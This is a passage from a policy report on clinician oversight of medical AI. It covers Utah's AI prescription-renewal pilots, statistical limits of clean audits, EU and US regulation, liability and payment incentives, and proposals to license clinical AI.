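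For small error rates, the solution is close to 3/n, the rule of thumb for clean audits, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 250 cases, the bound is 1.2%. If the AI made serious errors in 1.2% of cases, about 1 in 20 runs of 250 cases would still contain none.

A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments, has a shorter first stage. Doctors review prescriptions before release for the first 100 patients and after release for the next 400 (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

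| Cases reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's review before release |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's review before release |
| 500 | 0.6% | Both of Nolla's full-review stages |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Both of Doctronic's full-review stages |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Neither pilot |

The 3% bound also applies to rare harms in the 100 supervised AMIE chats in Boston. Over 100,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean ten. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, 120 times as many cases as in Doctronic's first stage. If doctors reviewed only a 10% sample, the AI would have to issue 300,000 renewals before they had reviewed 30,000. A single serious error among the first 250 cases would raise the bound from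 1.2% to about 1.9%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers catch 60% of them, finding none in 250 cases rules out only serious-error rates above 2%. If they catch a third, as doctors did with AI-drafted messages in Biro and Ratwani's simulation, it rules out only rates above 3.6%. Reviewers also judge whether a renewal looks right on the day, but a drug that is slowly damaging a patient's kidneys may not cause obvious harm for months.

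The overall rate can also hide frequent errors in a dangerous group of drugs. With about 190 medicines covered, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If ten of them took a blood thinner and all ten renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still plausibly be 25%. It would make sense to withdraw review one drug class at a time, as Politico's account of the plan suggested, and to keep it longest for drugs where an error could cause a fatal bleed.

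The 1.2% figure is an upper bound, so the AI's true error rate may be far lower. Doctors make errors in ordinary renewals too, and Utah hasn't measured how often. If they make serious errors in 1% of renewals, an AI whose rate is known only to be below 1.2% could already be as safe. To find out, the state would have to put a sample of doctors' ordinary renewals through the same review.

### What the critics say and how the state replies

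Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also wrote to the board in June to express concern and ask for strong safeguards.

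Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then considers whether the drug is the cause. Another critic, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI cannot.

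Officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that it was operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill. This is a fair defence of the first stage, but not of the later ones, when doctors will no longer review every refill.

The state made a better argument in its May memorandum, which compares the AI with how patients actually get renewals. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval if the drug isn't a controlled substance. An estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Patients who would otherwise get a cursory approval or run out of medicine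 may be little worse off without the doctor's review.

But the memorandum also concedes the critics' main point, that past test results and examinations are most useful in long-term illness and that one exchange with an AI does not reliably capture them. An emergency refill also covers only a short gap, while AI renewals can be repeated until the patient reaches the limit for her drug and has to see a clinician.

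Officials decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record for renewal. They recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share the record or have a free telehealth visit, and document the reasons when patients decline. They also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of renewable drugs, and to require regular doctor's visits and current laboratory results for some blood thinners. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

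The benefits are harder to assess than the safeguards. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, some of them related to cost. The AI can help only with the part that a quicker renewal would solve. In spring, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

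The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warns that AI working without physicians poses serious risks to patients and doctors. Becker's Hospital Review reports fears that people with addictions could manipulate the system and that the AI could miss subtle signs or drug interactions. The ban on controlled substances largely addresses the fear of manipulation.

Oskowitz replied that the AI performs more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot's results don't support so strong a claim. Doctronic also told regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those cases were urgent care consultations from its own study, not renewals.

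### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an AI error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, Becker's Hospital Review reported. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the state told Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims about renewals. A later presentation to the licensing board lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

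Mello also worries about "scope creep". Once a state has accepted a system, the company may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectables, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. The contract bars the AI from renewing drugs outside the agreed list, and the state must approve changes to the plan in writing.

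However, written approval doesn't solve the statistical problem, because a clean record on 250 patients applies only to the software that handled them and to similar patients and drugs. If Doctronic retunes its AI to escalate less often, or adds insulin to the list, the earlier cases provide little evidence about the new risk. A consistent plan would return the affected cases to full review after each major change, and the company would again have to pay doctors to do it.

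### Similar pilots

Legion Health's Utah pilot for psychiatric prescriptions withdraws review in almost the same three stages. Nolla's pilot goes further by letting its AI write first prescriptions as well as renewals. The Nolla pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers eight creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne. Full review ends after the first 500 patients, and a physician will then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. This shorter period of full review is easier to defend because the treatments' usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

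Utah has approved two more pilots, one by August AI for refills and one by Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight. The state has also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools with outside evaluators (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)). Intermountain's chief strategy officer expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, which would make full review harder to staff.

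Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. If several states ran the same pilot with the same software and pooled their reviewed cases, they could reach 30,000 much sooner than Utah could alone.

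## Law, liability and payment

Most health services have no waiver like the one Utah gave Doctronic. Legal duties, liability and payment rules can make them pay for expert review that costs more than the harm it prevents, or give them a reason to drop review that is worth keeping.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but does not require a person to review every medical case. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

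Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, so it does not require them to confirm diagnoses. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

European device law also leaves room for unreviewed output. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a certified tool from the company Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists. People regularly audit a sample. (Hardian is a consultancy, and Oxipit is its client.)

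The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will not apply until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it under device law, which applies to the vast majority. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not count as high-risk.

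The duties could still change before 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and a separate proposal would make device law the main framework.

Bignami and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act could cost €29,277 (about $34,000) a year for one AI system, plus €16,800 to €23,000 for certification. At $8 each, $34,000 would pay for about 4,300 reviews, or about two weeks of reviews for the invented service with 300 patients a night. The expense is therefore modest for a large service but heavy for a start-up with few patients.

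### What US regulators and states require

In the United States, keeping a doctor involved can take software out of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but never software that analyses medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the condition that matters most for oversight: the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

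In January 2026 the FDA announced that it no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. One of its examples, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should then review, revise and finalise.

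The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let the doctor do. It does not set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch, so a vendor can benefit from it even if doctors approve drafts within seconds. A vendor that removes the doctor has to take its software through FDA review as a medical device, which gives vendors a reason to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

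The FDA allows autonomous devices, and it authorised the first one for detecting diabetic retinopathy in 2018. It has been more cautious with generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a physician to review. This status speeds up the FDA's assessment but is not an approval.

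In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a firm that prepares FDA submissions, describes a grid that classifies devices by how independently the AI acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Once a device is on the market, independent clinicians might review a sample of its outputs.

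None of this is policy yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that drafting such guidance is a priority for the coming year. The ideas for monitoring devices after release may also need new legal powers, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

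Even with FDA authorisation, an AI could not prescribe the woman with the bladder infection her antibiotic at 2 a.m., because state law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

Some states, by contrast, restrict the use of clinical AI. Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. But they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

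On a plain reading, Illinois law would prohibit a commercial version of Therabot however much oversight it had, even if clinicians read every message. The ban protects people from bad chatbots, but it also denies a supervised one to people who would otherwise be on a waiting list.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI alone deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision. Software may still approve care by itself, so the law requires human review only where a mistake could delay or deny treatment. But it sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer might try to comply by having a professional sign off after a review as short as the 1.2 seconds ProPublica reported at Cigna.

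### What a signature is worth to a vendor

The decision rule for a human check counts harm to patients, but a company deciding whether to buy the check counts only the harm it would have to pay for. Let *s* be the share of a patient's loss that falls on the company, through damages, insurance premiums or lost business. With the other symbols as in the decision rule, the company gains from the review only when

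**s × p × d × L > c**

The table applies this to the hay fever question and the changing mole.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Gain from reviewing the hay fever answer, which costs $4 | Gain from reviewing the mole, which costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.03 | $10 |
| 10% | $0.05 | $20 |
| 100% | $0.50 | $200 |

A company that bears 5% of the loss would skip the mole review, although the review prevents far more harm than it costs. Many injured patients never sue, so a low share is realistic.

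*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that when AI only supports a decision, the physician may be held responsible as the final decision maker. Hospitals and developers can also be liable, so a doctor's signature may shift only part of the risk to the doctor. But suppose it shifts all of it. An unreviewed mole answer has an expected loss of $500 (1% of $50,000). A vendor that bears a tenth of this would pay up to $50 for the signature, even if the doctor caught no errors. A careful review costs $20 and a quick click perhaps $1, but both would give the vendor the same protection.

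Liability for the AI's mistakes then falls on the doctor, her employer or their insurer. A hospital should therefore demand a lower price for the software or a contract in which the vendor covers claims. Otherwise, the hospital pays for the software, the doctor's review and the AI's mistakes.

Hardian Health adds that manufacturers often leave the doctor's job vague. They may not say whether she can rely on the output or must assess the case independently. If she assesses every case from scratch, she needs about as long as she would without AI, so the review time ratio *r* is close to 1, while the vendor may have sold the product on an *r* of 0.1. If she has no time for a full assessment and a patient sues, a court may still ask why she did not do one.

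In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, a doctor who signs treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" if the AI's advice is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers in which responsibility stays with the clinician. According to two others, vendors and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence the decision.

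### The case against relying on the individual clinician

Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argued in the BMJ in May 2026 that "clinician in the loop", an idea health care borrowed from engineering, shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention must interpret each output for a particular patient and override systems whose workings they cannot see, which makes them the final guarantors of those systems' safety.

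The thyroid nodule example shows how liability can distort a doctor's check of the AI. Accepting the AI's false alarm is easier for the doctor to defend than overriding it, even if the patient has a needless biopsy. Doctors in this position will probably catch fewer of the AI's false positives, which lowers d for the same kind of error that a human check removed at low cost in eye screening.

Toro-Tobon and his colleagues also point out that regulation varies between AI tools. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but hospitals often build their own emergency risk scores, which are frequently unregulated, as are many of the general-purpose chatbots used in primary care. A doctor's review may be the only safeguard for an unregulated chatbot.

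Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides the work of governing AI among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that uses the product, and the clinician in the room. He argues that too much of this work falls on the clinician, and that the idea that she bears final responsibility poorly reflects modern medical practice.

His remedy has two stages, according to The Regulatory Review. For now, hospitals should give clinicians clear and limited oversight tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, developers should have to test their systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts should audit random samples once the systems are in use. Vendors could then no longer rely on attentive doctors to make up for weak products.

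One of Price's examples shows how difficult this would be. An algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it failed at other hospitals, because it had learned features of the original building and equipment. A central test or an audit that pools many sites might miss such a failure. Each hospital would need its own check, which small hospitals are least able to afford.

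### The defence of clinician review

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey by the World Endoscopy Organization in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Patients may answer differently if oversight means a higher price or a longer wait.

Doctors agree even more strongly. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by the physician network Sermo in which 99% said physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions independently. Doctors have an interest in the answer because their income and authority depend on it.

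The same article presents the opposing view of the investor Vinod Khosla, his son Neal and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. Neal Khosla co-founded Curai, the online clinic that promises clinician review of every AI-guided intake. The three argue that AI alone could come to outperform both physicians and physicians using AI, so a human check could make care worse. In terms of the decision rule, they expect reviewers' wrong corrections to cause more harm than reviewers prevent. That may already be the case for some tasks, but it has to be shown for each one.

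The best defence of review is that a licensed doctor can know the patient, can lose her licence and has insurance that pays when she is negligent. This holds even if she is no better than AI. If a service removes her before anyone else has accepted those responsibilities, an injured patient may have nobody to hold responsible. The dispute over Doctronic's terms of service in Utah arose from this problem. Toro-Tobon and Price give good reasons to move responsibility to developers and hospitals, but that should happen before review ends.

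### How fees keep the reviewer and shorten the review

Health insurers commonly pay for the work of a licensed professional. Suppose an insurer pays $40 for an online consultation signed by a clinician and nothing for an unsigned one. If the AI costs $2 and a four-minute clinician review costs $8, the clinic earns $30 with the review and loses $2 without it. The clinic will therefore keep reviewing every case, even simple questions about hay fever, however accurate the AI becomes. It can also raise its earnings to $36 by cutting the review to one minute.

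US clinics can bill for diabetic eye examinations under a code introduced in 2021 (CPT 92229) that covers retinal imaging with autonomous AI analysis. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has had a national price for it since 2022. The price covers equipment, staff and software but no physician's work. A primary care clinic can photograph a patient's retina, get a result during the visit and bill for it without an eye doctor reading the image. A separate code covers images that a physician interprets remotely.

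This removes the financial obstacle to unreviewed AI, but it can also discourage a useful check. In Singapore's model, having graders reread flagged images saved money by preventing unnecessary specialist visits. If a US clinic receives the same fee either way, it would pay for the rereading while the insurer saved the cost of the visits, so the clinic has no financial reason to add the check even when it would lower the total cost of care.

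An insurer could solve this by paying separately for a second look at flagged images. It would have to keep the fee below the break-even price of a reading and lower it as the AI became more specific.

A clinic paid a fixed yearly sum per patient has better incentives if that sum also covers specialist visits. The clinic then pays for both expert checks of the AI's output and the specialist visits caused by false alarms, so it gains by choosing the cheaper combination. But it may also drop a check whose benefit appears only years later, when the patient may have moved to another clinic.

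### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether AI should be licensed much as clinicians are. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* outlines the plan. A developer would obtain a licence for its base model, and the licensing authority would set the tasks the AI may perform and the minimum performance for each.

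Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how "digital boards" would enforce a clinical AI system's licence. The boards would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, demand fixes or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* explains that liability would depend on the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the AI performs on its own. Insurers could then price the developer's risk.

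Licensing would replace part of the cost per case with a fixed cost. Suppose, as an invented figure, that testing, monitoring and licence fees came to $2 million a year. Compared with full review at $8 per case, licensing would save money above 250,000 cases a year, but a developer with 25,000 cases would pay $80 for each. Developers would presumably pass the cost on to patients and insurers, and taxpayers would cover any part of the boards' budget that fees did not. High-risk functions would still need paid supervisors, so the savings would come mostly from simple cases.

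The comparison with doctors is imperfect. Suspending one doctor affects her own patients, but suspending a base model could immediately close every service that runs on it. A base model can also behave very differently depending on the instructions and safeguards a company adds. The FDA's discussion paper therefore proposes testing the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the proposal, also raises the difficulty of deciding who is responsible and of finding regulators with enough expertise.

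The idea has nevertheless gained support. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, excerpted by Hodges (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel link it to the shortage of doctors, which they say creates urgent demand for AI that works without review of each case. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US advocacy group, would create a state board for autonomous clinical practice and declare that regulations must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". That rule would help remove checks that mainly protect doctors' incomes, but opponents could also use it against useful checks, because somebody is paid for almost every human check.

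### Making developers and hospitals pay

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility by what each party can control. Developers would define the intended use, disclose limitations and validate updates. Hospitals would test the system locally, train staff and respond to incidents, and clinicians would interpret the output for their own patients. *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet article, likewise criticizes current governance for placing responsibility on individuals and obscuring the role of institutions.

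Full liability would give developers a reason to pay for expert review when it saves more than it costs. In the mole example, a developer that paid for every loss would expect to pay $500 per case without review and $320 with it ($300 in claims and $20 for the review), so it would choose review. For the hay fever question, it would expect to pay $1 without review and $4.50 with it, so it would release the answer unreviewed. The developer would also save money on every error it prevented by improving the AI. Insurance would have to be compulsory, since a small company could otherwise go bankrupt and leave patients unpaid.

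Developers would charge more for their systems, and the increase could be excessive. A doctor normally pays only for negligent mistakes. If a developer had to pay for every mistake, its AI could cost more to insure than a doctor even if it made half as many errors. A fairer rule would hold both to the same standard, but someone has to define that standard. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA has asked a similar question about testing and suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. A developer would find the second standard easier to meet.

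### Matching oversight to risk

Risk-tiered oversight is probably the cheapest of these reforms to introduce, because it can use existing law. Article 14 already requires measures that match the risk, and the FDA's grid could serve the same purpose. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supports the grid's general approach. Services would save the $4 they spend on each hay fever answer and could spend some of that money on reviewing moles.

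Companies would have a reason to claim the lowest tier they could. A conversation can also change tiers, for example when someone who asked about hay fever tablets mentions that he can't breathe. A regulator would have to test whole conversations and audit how companies classify them, funded by company fees or taxes.

Tiers based on autonomy and severity also do not account for the catch rate, d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. They could require a doctor to review every high-risk case even if she catches almost none of the errors, and the service would then pay for protection that patients do not get. Regulators could instead accept human review as a safeguard only where the service has measured d, for instance with planted errors. The test would take up reviewers' time, and if the result was poor, the service could either allow more time per case or find another safeguard.
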